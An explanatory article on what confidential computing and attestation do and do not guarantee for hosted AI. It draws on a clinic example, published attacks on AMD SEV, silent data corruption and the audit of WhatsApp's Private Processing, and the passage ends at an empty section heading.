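# Common misreadings of what confidential computing guarantees

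## What confidential computing promises, and under what conditions

Confidential computing is a set of hardware techniques for running a program on someone else's computer while keeping that computer's owner from reading or altering the data. Chip makers build these techniques into server processors, and the large cloud companies rent out machines that have them. Graphics processors, the chips that run most AI models, now support them too. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* page describes them as a way to protect a model and the prompts sent to it.

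Confidential computing is meant to fill a gap in ordinary encryption. Disk encryption and encrypted web connections work well for data at rest (on a disk) and data in transit (moving across a network). They don't protect data in use, which is data in memory or in the processor while a program works on it. A normal program cannot add up figures or summarise a letter while the data is encrypted. It has to decrypt the data first, and from then on a readable copy sits in memory.

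On a rented machine, other people's software can reach that copy. Cloud companies divide each physical computer into virtual machines, and a program called the hypervisor starts them, schedules them and allocates their memory. Conventionally, the hypervisor can read and write everything in every virtual machine. *Hardware VM Isolation in the Cloud*, an article in Communications of the ACM about AMD's technology, lists software bugs, malicious insiders and stray crash dumps as ways private data can leak, often unnoticed. Cloud companies respond with background checks and access audits. Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026), in *AMD SEV-SNP*, a technical primer, point out that these controls are administrative and do not change what the hypervisor can access.

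Fully homomorphic encryption, a purely mathematical approach, lets a computer calculate on encrypted data without decrypting it. In *Confidential computing* (2025), the Swiss National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) expects it to be the long-term solution but considers today's methods too inefficient for general work. Confidential computing relies on trusted hardware instead.

A clinic that wants a language model to summarise its patient notes might send them to a service operator, a company that runs the model and charges for access. The service operator might rent its machines from a cloud provider, and the processors in those machines come from chip makers, such as AMD for the main processor and NVIDIA for the graphics processors. The clinic has a contract with the service operator but perhaps no dealings with the other companies. Yet in a conventional set-up, an administrator at the cloud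 provider with enough privileges could copy the notes out of memory while the model works on them.

### The definition

The standard definition of confidential computing comes from the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body of hardware vendors, cloud providers and software developers. Its paper *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022) defines the term as "the protection of data in use" through computation in a "hardware-based, attested Trusted Execution Environment". A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a processor's working space that the hardware isolates from all other software on the machine, including the operating system. "Attested" means that the environment can supply signed evidence of what it is and what was loaded into it.

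The Consortium says a TEE provides "a level of assurance" of three properties. Data confidentiality means unauthorized parties cannot view data while it is in use inside the TEE. Data integrity means they cannot add, remove or alter that data. Code integrity means they cannot add, remove or alter code running in the TEE. Only some TEEs also keep the code secret.

The Consortium's list of parties that may be "unauthorized" includes other programs on the machine, the hypervisor, system administrators, service providers, the owner of the infrastructure and anyone else with physical access. Its stated aim is only to make this route of attack no longer "economically or logically viable". The Consortium adds that state attackers and some academic institutions may weigh the costs differently, and that absolute security does not exist.

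### Inside the processor

The French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, in its *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025), breaks the work of a TEE into three steps:

1. The processor reads data from memory and decrypts it with a key specific to the running workload.
2. The program works on the readable data inside the TEE, where the hardware keeps other software out.
3. The processor encrypts the changed data again as it leaves the TEE on its way back to memory.

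Data is in readable form while the processor computes on it. Encryption protects the data in the memory chips and on the wiring that leads to them, and hardware access checks protect it inside the processor.

In AMD's version, a small security processor on the same chip generates a random key for each virtual machine and loads it into the memory controller, the circuit that handles traffic to and from memory. The hypervisor therefore never holds the key. When the virtual machine pauses, the hardware also encrypts its registers, the small stores that hold values during a calculation.

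Encryption alone does not provide integrity. A hypervisor that cannot read a page of memory can still save the encrypted contents and put them back later, and the program then reads stale data without detecting the change. AMD's earlier designs encrypted memory but had no defence against this. The current design adds a table that records, for each four-kilobyte page, which virtual machine owns it and the address where it belongs. The hardware checks the table whenever a program reads or writes a private page. As a result, according to Asad and colleagues, a program that reads a private page gets either the value it last wrote there or an error. In the clinic's case, a hostile host (the machine outside the TEE and the software that controls it) could make the job fail, but it could not replace a patient's record in memory with last month's version without being detected.

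The hardware's protection ends at the edge of the TEE. Disk and network traffic pass through equipment that the host controls, so the program has to encrypt that traffic itself.

Three products matter most for hosted AI. AMD's SEV-SNP, available on its server processors since 2021, encrypts a whole virtual machine and checks the integrity of its memory. Intel's TDX likewise isolates whole virtual machines, which Intel calls trust domains. NVIDIA's GPU confidential computing extends the protection from the main processor to its Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin GPUs. A virtual machine that runs inside a TEE, as with SEV-SNP and TDX, is called a confidential virtual machine.

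Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025) explain in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* that NVIDIA's product needs a main processor with Intel's or AMD's technology. The NVIDIA driver inside the confidential virtual machine and the firmware on the graphics processor establish a session key. Encrypted data then usually travels between the two chips through a staging area in ordinary memory. The host can read this memory but cannot decrypt the data. The chip generation matters for large models that need several graphics processors at once. In the eight-processor mode on Hopper, traffic between graphics processors is unencrypted, whereas Blackwell encrypts it.

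### Who still has to be trusted

The trusted computing base, or TCB, is security engineers' term for everything that must work as intended. NCSC explains that users must assume a component is trustworthy when they cannot prove or verify its security, so "trusted" does not mean proven secure. The need for such assumptions is a reason to keep the TCB small.

For the clinic, confidential computing removes the hypervisor, the host's operating system and the cloud provider's administrators from the TCB. ANSSI divides what remains into two parts. The manufacturer's part is the processor, its memory encryption and the firmware, which is low-level software that the chip maker supplies and signs. The user's part is everything that runs inside the TEE: an operating system, the software that runs the model, and whatever the service operator has added. The service operator chose that software, so how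 much of the notes the operator can see depends on what the software does with them. ANSSI adds that the division is less clear in practice, because cloud providers often insert their own code, such as the firmware for the early stages of start-up, into confidential virtual machines.

Asad and colleagues write that a customer trades trust in many parties for concentrated trust in one, the chip maker. Outsiders have limited means of checking whether that trust is deserved. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) pieces the design together from fragmented and incomplete information, because only one component of the system, a driver module, is open source. It offers reasoned speculation about some parts that experiments could not reach.

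### How the clinic can check

Isolation helps the clinic only if the clinic can tell that it is on. A dishonest host could run the same program without isolation, or run a different program, and lie about it. Attestation is the procedure the clinic uses to check both.

Attestation begins with a measurement, a cryptographic hash of the software loaded into the TEE, normally taken at launch. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes completely if the input changes at all. On AMD's chips, the security processor computes the measurement page by page, and each step includes the previous step's result. Changing one byte, or loading the same pages in a different order, therefore gives a different final value.

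The processor puts the measurement into an attestation report, a signed statement that also gives the firmware version and a short field for the program or the requester to fill. The signing key derives from secrets that the manufacturer fused into the chip, and the chip maker publishes certificates that tie the key to genuine hardware. In the clinic's case the exchange could run as follows:

1. The clinic's software connects to the service and sends a nonce, a random number for one-time use.
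2. The program in the TEE requests a report whose short field binds the nonce to the encryption key for this connection.
3. The processor signs the report, and the program sends it back.
4. The clinic's software checks the signature against the chip maker's certificates, rejects outdated firmware, confirms the nonce and compares the measurement with a reference value.
5. If everything matches, the clinic sends the notes, encrypted so that only the program in the TEE can read them.

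The nonce provides freshness, the assurance that the report belongs to this connection and is not a stored copy. The reference value is the measurement the clinic expects to see. It must come from a source the clinic trusts, and someone must compute it in advance from the software itself. Asad and colleagues note that this requires every build of the software to be identical to the byte, and even a stray timestamp can make the measurements differ. A clinic is unlikely to do this alone and will probably rely on a published value or an outside auditor, so the strength of the whole check depends on that publisher or auditor.

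The protection takes effect at step 5. The report protects nothing unless someone checks it, and a failed check is harmless as long as the notes have not left the clinic. The program also has to start without any secrets it needs and receive them only after it has passed the check. ANSSI explains that the program's image passes through the host unencrypted before launch, so a password or key stored inside it could be stolen.

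NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* applies the rule to the model. The model's owner encrypts its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and leaves the key with a key service. The key service releases the key into the confidential virtual machine only after a verifier has checked fresh evidence from the main processor and the graphics processor against reference values. The model's owner and the clinic can each hold back what they want to protect until the evidence satisfies them. Slides by AMD describe this as delegation, meaning that whoever owns the virtual machine decides whether to trust it.

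### The promise is a conditional

Confidential computing prevents the host from reading the data in the TEE or changing it without detection if the chip maker's hardware and firmware are sound, the measured software is the right software, and the design covers the kind of attack being used. NCSC also states the guarantee conditionally, saying that the operator of the machine has no access to the data "provided that the hardware fully meets the confidentiality requirements".

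The hardware condition has failed before. Asad and colleagues report that researchers combined several firmware flaws on the first generation of SEV-SNP chips, extracted the secret from which the signing keys are derived, and could then forge attestation reports. A forged report would have passed every step of the clinic's check. The software condition can fail even when the hardware works perfectly. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* lists threats that confidential computing does not protect against, including a malicious software image, vulnerable code for running the model, and an application that writes its users' data to a log.

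As for the kinds of attack, the designs leave out four things as standard:

- The host decides when the virtual machine runs and can starve it or switch it off, so the guarantee does not include availability.
- Side channels, meaning leaks through timing, memory access and other effects of a computation, remain possible, and the Consortium treats the absence of exploitable ones as an assumption behind the promise.
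- An attacker with the running machine at hand and specialised equipment may be able to break the isolation, and chip makers place at least the more sophisticated physical attacks outside their threat models.
- If the protected program has a bug, an attacker can exploit it through ordinary input just as on any other computer.

Government agencies disagree about how much protection this conditional guarantee gives in practice. NCSC holds that the cloud provider fundamentally cannot access the data, calls many of the known attacks theoretical, and wants confidential computing adopted for security-critical applications where possible and affordable. ANSSI, five months later, also recommends switching it on, but as one layer of defence among several. It considers the technology insufficient against a hostile administrator who mounts targeted, active attacks, and tells users who fear such an attack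 to change providers or use hardware they control. ANSSI bases its position on a long list of published attacks, and its advice is safer for a clinic that sees its cloud provider as a possible attacker. The two agencies give much the same advice for a clinic worried about a curious employee or a careless memory dump.

Sales material tends to drop the conditions. Intel's product page describes data in memory as "opaque" to cloud providers and mentions only in the small print that no product can be absolutely secure. According to ANSSI, commercial providers often present confidential computing as equivalent to running the work on one's own premises. A clinic that takes these descriptions literally may conclude that encrypted memory proves the model's summary correct, or that a valid attestation report proves what software is running now and where the machine is. It may assume that an attested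 model must be safe and must behave as it did last month. It may also expect that encrypting the content prevents any leak about its patients, and that the service will be available when a doctor needs it. It may read "the provider cannot access your data" as true of every company involved and in all circumstances, even when the machine's owner is willing to physically open it.

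## Encrypted memory does not prove a correct result

Suppose the clinic's software has checked an attestation report, sent its data to a confidential virtual machine and received an answer. The answer can still be wrong, even if nobody could read or tamper with the data on the way. Careful descriptions of the technology can suggest otherwise. ANSSI, which is sceptical of confidential computing in other respects, describes its promise as the ability to run code remotely and "have it compute the expected result" despite a hostile host. That holds if "expected" means whatever the loaded program produces on a processor that is working properly, but a doctor is more likely to take it to mean the right answer.

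The phrase "encryption in use" tends to bundle four properties, which have different sources:

| Property | What it means | What supplies it on AMD's chips |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Secrecy of memory | The host sees only encrypted data | Memory encryption |
| Integrity of memory | The program reads back what it last wrote, or gets an error | The Reverse Map Table and page validation, new in SEV-SNP |
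| Integrity of code | The program is the one in the measurement, and the host cannot change it | The launch measurement together with memory integrity |
| Correct computation | The output equals what the intended function gives on the intended input | No hardware feature |

The Consortium's definition covers secrecy and the integrity of data and code. It does not list correct computation.

### How a host could tamper with memory it could not read

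AMD's SEV, from 2016, and SEV-ES, which added register encryption a year later, encrypted memory without protecting its integrity. Their weak point was the way virtual machines find their data in memory.

A virtual machine uses its own numbering of memory pages. The hypervisor keeps a table that translates those numbers into real locations in the memory chips, which many customers share. The hypervisor therefore decides which encrypted page a program gets when it asks for an address. Asad and colleagues list four attacks that follow from the hypervisor's control over memory, none of which requires the encryption key. The hypervisor can point an address at a different page (remapping), put back an old copy of a page (replay), make two addresses share one page (aliasing), or overwrite a page with junk (corruption).

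*RMPocalypse* (Schlüter and Shinde, 2025) gives a small example of remapping. A program has a function that checks a login and returns zero if it is valid, and an unrelated function on another page that always returns zero. The hypervisor swaps the two pages in its table. When the program calls the login check, it now runs the other function and lets everybody in, even though no byte of either function has changed.

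Before the chips were on sale, Hetzelt and Buhren used AMD's published documents to build three proof-of-concept attacks, described in *Security Analysis of Encrypted Virtual Machines* (2016). They found that an attacker who controlled the translation table and could inject interrupts (signals that make a processor stop and do something else) could carry out a replay attack.

Two years later Morbitzer, Huber and colleagues (2018), in *SEVered*, used remapping on real hardware to read an encrypted machine's memory. Their target ran an ordinary web server that would send a certain file to anyone who asked. The attack went as follows:

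1. The attacker requests the file several times while the hypervisor records which pages the virtual machine touches. Comparing these with the pages touched for other requests leaves a handful of candidates for the page that holds the file.
2. The hypervisor changes its table so that the file's address leads to some other page of the same virtual machine.
3. The attacker requests the file again. The processor decrypts the other page with the virtual machine's own key, and the web server sends out the contents in readable form.

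For the two web servers in the test, finding the right page took no more than about 23 seconds, even under heavy traffic. By repeating the other two steps, the team extracted the machine's entire 2 gigabytes of memory at 79.4 kilobytes per second, which takes around seven hours. The hypervisor neither had nor needed the key, so without integrity protection the customer lost secrecy as well.

An attacker who changes an encrypted block cannot predict what it will decrypt to, so corruption looked like the least useful of the four attacks. AMD relied on this as an implicit protection and stored no check values. Intel's older SGX technology did store them, with significant overhead. *SEVurity* (2020) showed that unpredictability was too weak a defence. Its attack abused a hypervisor-emulated instruction to make the virtual machine encrypt data for the attacker, and placed arbitrary code inside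 a machine protected by SEV-ES.

AMD's white paper on SEV-SNP (2020) explains that SEV and SEV-ES were designed for a "benign but vulnerable" hypervisor, one that might have bugs but was not malicious. A customer who took "encrypted" to mean "tamper-proof" was assuming a guarantee that AMD had not made.

### What the Reverse Map Table added

SEV-SNP is designed to protect against a malicious hypervisor. According to AMD's white paper, SEV-SNP's integrity guarantee must hold even if the host has moved a page to disk or the whole virtual machine to another computer.

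AMD's Reverse Map Table records each page's owner and proper address. It is called "reverse" because it maps physical memory locations to the virtual machine's addresses, while the hypervisor's table maps the other way. In the login example, the swapped page's record contains the other function's address. This doesn't match the address the program requested, so the hardware blocks the access. The hardware also blocks the hypervisor from writing to pages that belong to a virtual machine, which prevents replay and corruption through such writes.

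Preventing remapping required one more mechanism, because a hypervisor must be able to hand out new pages and could assign one to an address already in use. AMD calls this mechanism page validation. Each record has a "validated" mark, which the hardware clears whenever the hypervisor changes the record and which only the virtual machine can set again. If the virtual machine finds an unvalidated page at an address it had already accepted, the host has switched the page and the virtual machine should stop. This check depends on the customer's software. Asad and colleagues warn that if a virtual machine accepts the same address twice, the host can switch between the two pages at will.

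These checks stop attacks by software, but not physical replay attacks on memory such as DDRop. They also depend on the table being correct. Schlüter and Shinde found that a hostile hypervisor could write to the table while AMD's security processor was still setting it up. One corrupted record was enough to undo all the guarantees, and the researchers used the flaw to fake attestation and inject code. AMD acknowledged the vulnerability, CVE-2025-0033.

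### A signed dose that is wrong

Suppose the hardware does everything AMD intends, and the clinic also uses a dose calculator in a TEE. The calculator is meant to convert a child's weight from pounds to kilograms and multiply it by the prescribed dose per kilogram, but the developer forgot the conversion.

A child weighs 44 pounds, or about 20 kilograms, and the prescription is 15 milligrams of a drug per kilogram of body weight. The right dose is about 300 milligrams, but the program multiplies 15 by the weight in pounds and returns 660.

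The clinic wants evidence, so the program has the result signed. Here P is the program, x is the input, y is the output, and H is a cryptographic hash function. The attestation report already contains the measurement, H(P). The program fills the report's 64-byte field with a hash of H(x) and y together, and the processor signs the report. The clinic's software verifies the signature and confirms that the measurement matches the reference value. It then hashes its own copy of the input, combines that hash with y, and confirms that the hash of the two matches the field.

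From the signature alone, the clinic can conclude that:

- a genuine processor with the stated firmware produced the report;
- the TEE started with software whose hash is H(P);
- software in that TEE asked the processor to sign a field that commits it to this input and this output.

Concluding that "P computed 660 from this input" also requires someone to read P and confirm that it submits only results it has computed. The clinic has to assume that no attacker took over the program after launch and that the processor calculated properly. Even then, the clinic can conclude only that y = P(x). Every check passes here even though the dose is more than double what it should be. The signature is no evidence that 660 milligrams is the intended dose, that the child weighs 44 pounds, or that 15 milligrams per kilogram suits this drug.

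The input can be wrong even if the program has no bugs. Suppose the calculator looks up the dose per kilogram in a table on the host's disk. If H(x) covers only the weight, the signature does not cover the table. Disk encryption hides the table's contents from the host but does not by itself stop the host from supplying last year's copy. This is the replay problem again, on disk instead of in memory. ANSSI tells developers to treat everything that comes from the host as untrusted. Asad and colleagues note that a virtual machine generally cannot directly validate what a device sends it. The developer would have to add a check, such as a signed version number that the clinic sends with the request.

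A hostile host can also try to disrupt a correct program as it runs. ANSSI cites several demonstrations in which the hypervisor injected unexpected interrupts to change the order in which a confidential virtual machine ran its instructions. AMD offers modes that restrict interrupts, but they are optional.

### Processors that miscalculate

A correct program with the right input can still produce a wrong result if the processor miscalculates. Software developers normally assume that processors compute correctly, but the largest data centre operators have found that they can't rely on this. Engineers call it silent data corruption when a run ends normally, with no error message, but gives a different output from the one a healthy machine would give.

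From measurements across Google's machines, Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* that about 1,000 chips in every million silently corrupt data because of manufacturing defects that factory tests missed. The figure ranged from 318 to 1,857 per million across eleven computing platforms. They regard these figures as lower bounds because their own tests cannot find every bad chip. Meta (2025) gives a similar rate of about one fault per thousand devices. *Understanding Silent Data Corruptions in a Large Production CPU Population* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a study of more than a million processors, lists incorrect calculations and lost data among the effects.

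A bad chip gives wrong results only some of the time. The known bad processors at Google produced incorrect outputs at a median rate of 820,000 per billion hours of checking, or about one every 1,200 hours (50 days). The rate was slightly higher for defective AI accelerators. If the median is typical, combining the processor error rate with the share of processors that are bad gives roughly one wrong output per million hours for a processor picked at random. The risk is uneven, however. Most customers will never encounter the problem, but one whose work keeps running on a bad chip may get wrong results repeatedly.

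Attestation does not detect defective chips. A defective processor is still genuine, holds real signing keys and loads exactly the measured program. If one of its cores adds two numbers wrongly, the Reverse Map Table ensures that the program later reads back the same wrong sum. Error-correcting memory doesn't help either. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 23 defective graphics processors from ByteDance's clusters and found the faults in the circuits that calculate, which memory correction does not cover. The usual synthetic stress tests missed more than 60% of the defective devices. Only a quarter of the faults came to light before deployment, and 40% appeared around a year afterwards, so passing a cloud provider's test on delivery is weak evidence of the chip's condition today.

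ByteDance's cases occurred during model training. Meta writes that the same faults also affect models in use, including language models' output, and can reach thousands of users. Bugs in the software that serves a model can also change its answers. None of these measurements is specific to confidential machines, but a TEE runs on the same cores as other workloads, so there is no obvious reason to expect a lower fault rate.

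The direct remedy is to repeat the calculation on another machine and compare the results. This takes little extra computation for a dose calculator, but it doubles the bill for a large model. Comparing a large model's results is also awkward, because two correctly working machines can give slightly different results unless the operator has fixed the order of the arithmetic. *On the Vulnerability of FHE Computation to Silent Data Corruption* (2026) describes a technique that takes less computation for matrix multiplication, which makes up most of a neural network's work. The program carries checksums through the multiplication and tests whether they still agree at the end. The paper is about fully homomorphic encryption, which also needs such checks because computing on encrypted data does not prevent the processor from making arithmetic errors.

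### Proving the calculation

Verifiable computation is a family of cryptographic methods for directly proving that a result is correct. The party that runs a function f on an input x returns the output y with a proof, which the customer or anyone else can verify with a short check. If y is not f(x), nobody can feasibly produce a proof that passes, under standard cryptographic assumptions. The check does not depend on who made the chip, who owned the machine or whether a core was defective, because a wrong output would fail it.

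Such a proof gives much stronger assurance than a TEE's signature that the calculation was done correctly, but weaker assurance of privacy, because the machine that produces the proof usually has to see the input. "Zero-knowledge" versions hide chosen data, such as a model's weights, from the person who checks the proof, but they do not by themselves hide the clinic's notes from the company doing the computing.

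The other drawback is that producing a proof takes far more computation than running the function, because the proof has to account for every step of the arithmetic. This hardly matters for a dose calculator, which has few steps. But a large language model performs billions of operations for each word it writes, so the extra computation is a serious obstacle to proving its answers routinely.

A proof would not have prevented the child's overdose either. If f is the calculator with the missing conversion, then f(x) is 660 and the proof passes. The customer still has to know that f is the right function.

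One way to prove that a result is correct is to use a program logic, a set of rules for deriving statements about what a program does from its code. *Cerisier* (Rousseau, Carnier and colleagues, 2026) presents the first program logic that handles attested programs together with the trusted and untrusted software around them. In its leading example, a client wants the result of a heavy computation and can get it only through an untrusted program. That program starts an enclave, which is a TEE for a single component. The enclave computes the result (here just 42), signs it with a key tied to the enclave's identity, and passes it back through the untrusted program. The client checks the identity and the signature, then asserts that the value is 42.

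Rousseau and colleagues prove that this assertion holds whatever the untrusted program does. They first show from the enclave's code that the enclave signs only 42, then reason about the client's code in the same way. They have no code to reason about for the untrusted program, so they use what they call a universal contract, a statement that holds for arbitrary code. It guarantees that unknown code cannot pass off a value as the enclave's unless the value satisfies the property they proved for the enclave. The proof assistant Rocq checks the whole argument.

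Attestation identifies the code, and the proof establishes a fact about that code. Together they support a claim about the result, which neither would do alone. For the dose calculator, the developer would replace "the value is 42" with "the value is the weight in pounds, converted to kilograms, times the dose per kilogram". The proof would then fail on the faulty program and expose the missing conversion. If the specification also omitted the conversion, the proof would succeed.

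The approach is still far from covering hosted AI. Cerisier models a capability machine, a type of processor on which programs can reach memory only through unforgeable tokens, and it handles attestation between programs on the same computer. Rousseau and colleagues believe the technique carries over to trusted computing in general, but they have not applied it to SEV-SNP or TDX. The model also assumes that each instruction does what it should, so it does not cover defective chips. The hardest part may be writing the specification. It is easy to write down what a dose calculator should return, but nobody has a comparable formula for a faithful summary of a patient's notes.

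### What attested execution is good evidence for

An engineer who builds these systems might reply that this standard is too strict, since nobody expects an ordinary server to prove its results mathematically. If the hardware is sound, the program is right and the input is authentic, an attested result is excellent evidence of a correct one, and the measured rate of silent corruption is low enough to ignore for most purposes.

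That is largely true, and Cerisier proves it for a small example, but the conclusion depends mostly on the assumptions. Attestation and memory integrity rule out one important cause of a wrong answer, tampering by the host with the program or its memory, which a conventional server leaves possible. This helps a clinic that distrusts its cloud provider a good deal, but it helps much less if the clinic's concern is an overdose, because a hostile host was probably never the most likely cause. Mistakes in units are a far more ordinary cause, and the TEE runs code that contains them just as it runs correct code.

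The clinic therefore needs separate evidence that the calculator is right, such as a pharmacist's set of worked cases covering light and heavy patients and both units of weight. The clinic can then use the attestation measurement to confirm that the version in use is the one the pharmacist tested. If the tests miss an error, the clinic can use the signed records to identify which results came from the faulty version and trace the other children who received them.

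## What a valid attestation report says about software, time and place

The clinic with the dose calculator needed attestation only to confirm that the version in use was the one the pharmacist had tested, and a valid report can do that. The report's fields alone do not show that the software is trustworthy, that it has not changed since it started, or that the machine is in a particular company's data centre, though customers often draw such conclusions.

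On AMD's current chips, a report is a file of about one kilobyte. Asad and colleagues, who work for the confidential computing company Confidential.ai, describe its layout in detail. The main parts are these:

| Part of the report | What a verifier can conclude from it | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Signature | A genuine AMD processor produced the report | Who owns the processor and where it is |
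| Firmware versions | Which firmware and microcode the processor has | Whether that firmware has flaws nobody has found yet |
| Policy and platform flags | Debugging is off and certain optional protections are on | Protections that have no flag |
| Launch measurement | Which bytes the processor loaded at launch | Whether the software is any good, and what happened later |
| Requester's data (64 bytes) | Software in the virtual machine submitted these bytes for signing | Whether the bytes are true |
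| Host's data | The hypervisor supplied these bytes | Whether the bytes are true |

A verifier checks the signature by following a chain of three keys. AMD's root key signs an intermediate key for each processor family, and the intermediate key signs a certificate for a key that belongs to one chip with one set of firmware versions. The verifier should keep its own copy of AMD's root key, because an attacker on the network could otherwise supply a false one. It should also check AMD's list of revoked certificates. If every check passes and nobody has stolen the chip's secrets, the report came from a genuine AMD chip.

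The report gives the firmware version at launch, the current version, the version tied to the signing key, and the oldest version the chip will roll back to. These versions can differ. After an update, a chip may run new firmware but still sign with the key for the old version, because AMD needs time to issue new certificates. The newest report format also lists which fixes for known vulnerabilities were active at launch and which are active now.

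The flags matter because a valid report can describe an unprotected machine. One flag permits debugging, which lets the host inspect the virtual machine's memory. A verifier that checks the signature and the measurement but ignores this flag could send patient notes to a machine whose owner can read them.

Asad and colleagues end with two lists. The first, of what attestation proves, matches the table except for one addition: a specific party authorised the launch, if the owner of the virtual machine used an optional feature for this. According to the second list, attestation does not prove that:

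- the code is correct or secure;
- the virtual machine has escaped compromise since launch;
- the hypervisor behaves properly outside the protected boundary;
- side channels leak nothing;
- a closed-source program does what its vendor claims.

Confidential.ai sells this technology, so the second list runs against its commercial interest and deserves some weight. The underlying point is that a measurement is "an identity, not a behavioural assertion". Software with a hidden backdoor still has a hash, and the processor will sign it. A verifier that already knows the backdoored version can reject it, but one that has never examined the software learns nothing about its quality from the hash.

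### What escapes the launch measurement

In a typical launch, the measurement covers the virtual machine's firmware, the kernel (the core of the operating system), a small temporary file system used at start-up, the kernel's command line, and the processor's initial state. It does not cover file systems that the machine mounts from disk afterwards, code it downloads, or anything that changes while it runs. For hosted AI, the measurement can leave out most of what matters, because the model's weights and the software that runs the model are usually too large to load at launch.

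The measurement also omits the contents of some memory pages that are present at launch. One of these pages holds keys that the security processor generates afresh each time. If the processor hashed those keys, every launch would produce a different measurement and nobody could compute a reference value in advance, so the processor records only the page's address.

Developers extend the measurement by chaining. Each piece of software that the measurement covers checks the next piece before using it. A common Linux tool for disks, dm-verity, works like this:

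1. Before launch, the developer hashes every block of the disk, then hashes groups of those hashes, and continues upwards until a single root hash remains.
2. The developer places the root hash in the kernel's command line, which the launch measurement covers.
3. Whenever the running machine reads a block, the kernel recomputes the hashes on the path from that block to the root and refuses the block if they don't match.

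If one byte on the disk changes, the disk no longer matches the root hash, and changing the root hash to hide this alters the launch measurement. The 48-byte measurement can therefore cover a disk of many gigabytes.

Disk hashes work only for content that the developer knows in advance. For anything else, the machine can record hashes as it runs in a virtual TPM, a software version of the security chip found in most laptops. The virtual TPM can also withhold a key unless the recorded hashes match the expected values. The customer then has to trust whoever controls the virtual TPM's own keys. In a talk to internet engineers, TU Dresden researcher Sardar (2025) asked who owns the seed for the virtual TPM's main key in Microsoft's Azure cloud, and who signs that key. ANSSI wants cloud providers to let customers attest the entire TCB, but this helps little when the firmware is closed and the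 customer can't examine it.

A chain also has to include every input that can affect the program. Auditors of a very large AI service found several inputs that the service had left out.

### The audit of WhatsApp's Private Processing

WhatsApp encrypts messages end to end, so its owner, Meta, cannot read them in transit. But to get an AI summary of a long chat, a user's phone has to send readable text to a large model running elsewhere. Meta built Private Processing to handle these requests. It runs the model in confidential virtual machines on AMD processors with NVIDIA's protected GPUs, and Meta intends it to keep out even its own engineers.

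Before the launch, Meta hired the security firm Trail of Bits to look for weaknesses. *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) describes the review. Six consultants spent 12 engineer-weeks on it in February 2025, with full access to the source code, and assumed an attacker inside Meta with physical access to the machines. They found 28 issues, eight of them high-severity. Meta fully resolved six of those eight before launch and partly resolved the other two. Across all 28, it resolved 16 and partly resolved four. The eight it did not resolve were of low or informational severity.

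Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* explains the firm's most instructive findings. Two of them concerned inputs that the measurement did not cover.

One input was a configuration file with environment variables, which are settings that programs read when they start. The virtual machine loaded this file after the processor took the measurement. Some environment variables make the operating system load extra code into a program, so an insider at Meta could have used the file to run malicious code inside the TEE, for example to copy every message to another server. The attestation report would still have verified. Meta now limits the characters allowed in these settings and rejects variables known to be dangerous.

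The other input was a set of ACPI tables, which describe a computer's hardware to its operating system. In a virtual machine, the hypervisor can supply them. A hostile hypervisor could have described a nonexistent device, and the operating system would have given that device access to memory that should have stayed private. This could have leaked messages or encryption keys, and the report would again have been valid. Meta wrote a custom bootloader that verifies the tables' signatures during start-up, so tampering with them now changes the measurement.

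In its two repairs, Meta added the tables to the measurement but left the settings file out and treats the file's contents as potentially hostile. Leaving the file out lets operators change a setting without publishing a new reference value, but this approach depends on Meta having thought of every dangerous setting.

A third finding concerned firmware. AMD regularly patches flaws in its security firmware, and WhatsApp's app did check that the version was recent enough. But it took the version from the attestation report, where the firmware itself had written it. An attacker who had compromised an old, vulnerable version could have made it claim to be a newer one. The app now checks the version in AMD's certificate. This works because each chip derives a different signing key for each firmware version, and AMD certifies each key separately. Old firmware can write any number into a report,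 but it can sign only with the old version's key. (The repair doesn't help if an attacker has extracted the chip's underlying secret, which yields the keys for all versions.)

Trail of Bits also found that the servers running the language model did not verify NVIDIA's attestation of the GPU, and rated the problem high severity. AMD's report covers the virtual machine on the main processor, so if the model runs on a GPU, the customer needs separate evidence about that chip. Hess and colleagues recommended another review once Meta had finished its system for providing that evidence.

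In their audit, Hess and colleagues found no sign that Meta could see user data during processing or that the system kept it afterwards, and they confirmed that WhatsApp's app refuses to connect when the evidence shows tampering. Trail of Bits describes the problems as gaps in implementation rather than fundamental flaws in TEEs, and expects other companies to make the same mistakes. Both judgments seem right. But in each of these cases, a customer who checked only the attestation report would have found it valid and seen nothing wrong. The reviewers found the problems by reading code and running modified hypervisors.

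### How a hash gets its meaning

A measurement is useful only if somebody can connect the hash to particular software and say what that software does. This takes some work outside the TEE:

1. Independent experts read the source code.
2. They build the program from that source and confirm that they get the same hash as the publisher.
3. The publisher enters the hash in a public log that allows additions but no deletions, and customers' software rejects any hash that isn't in the log.

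The second step works only if the build is reproducible, meaning that the same source code always produces a byte-for-byte identical program. Otherwise, experts may approve source code while the service runs a program built from different code.

The log addresses a different danger: a service operator could prepare a special version for one customer and give that customer a matching reference value, so every check would pass. If the customer's software accepts only logged hashes, the operator has to record the special version publicly, where anyone can ask what it is for. The attack is still possible, but it is hard to hide for long.

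Apple goes furthest in this direction with Private Cloud Compute, the servers that handle AI requests too large for an iPhone. According to the blog Unmitigated Risk, Apple publishes every production build to a log, users' devices communicate only with servers whose measurements match the log, and outsiders can test the software in a virtual research environment.

Meta also requires its approved software to appear in a public append-only log, but Hess and colleagues found that outsiders could not rebuild the virtual machine images from public sources. Meta planned to release the finished images so researchers could examine the compiled code, but that is slower and more error-prone than reading source code. Trail of Bits rated this as a high-severity issue even though it does not directly give an attacker access. Three further issues, all since resolved, would have stopped researchers from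 listing all the images that handle user data. Hess and colleagues also asked Meta to commit to a maximum delay between logging an image and releasing it. Until an image is released, outsiders have only its hash and cannot inspect the image itself.

AMD lets customers avoid tracking every build. The owner of a virtual machine can sign the expected measurement in advance, and the processor completes the launch only if the actual measurement matches. Later reports include a hash of the signer's key, so a verifier can accept any software that this signer has approved. This is convenient when software changes weekly, but the customer has to trust the signer's judgement about every future version.

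### A flaw in software that Apple had published

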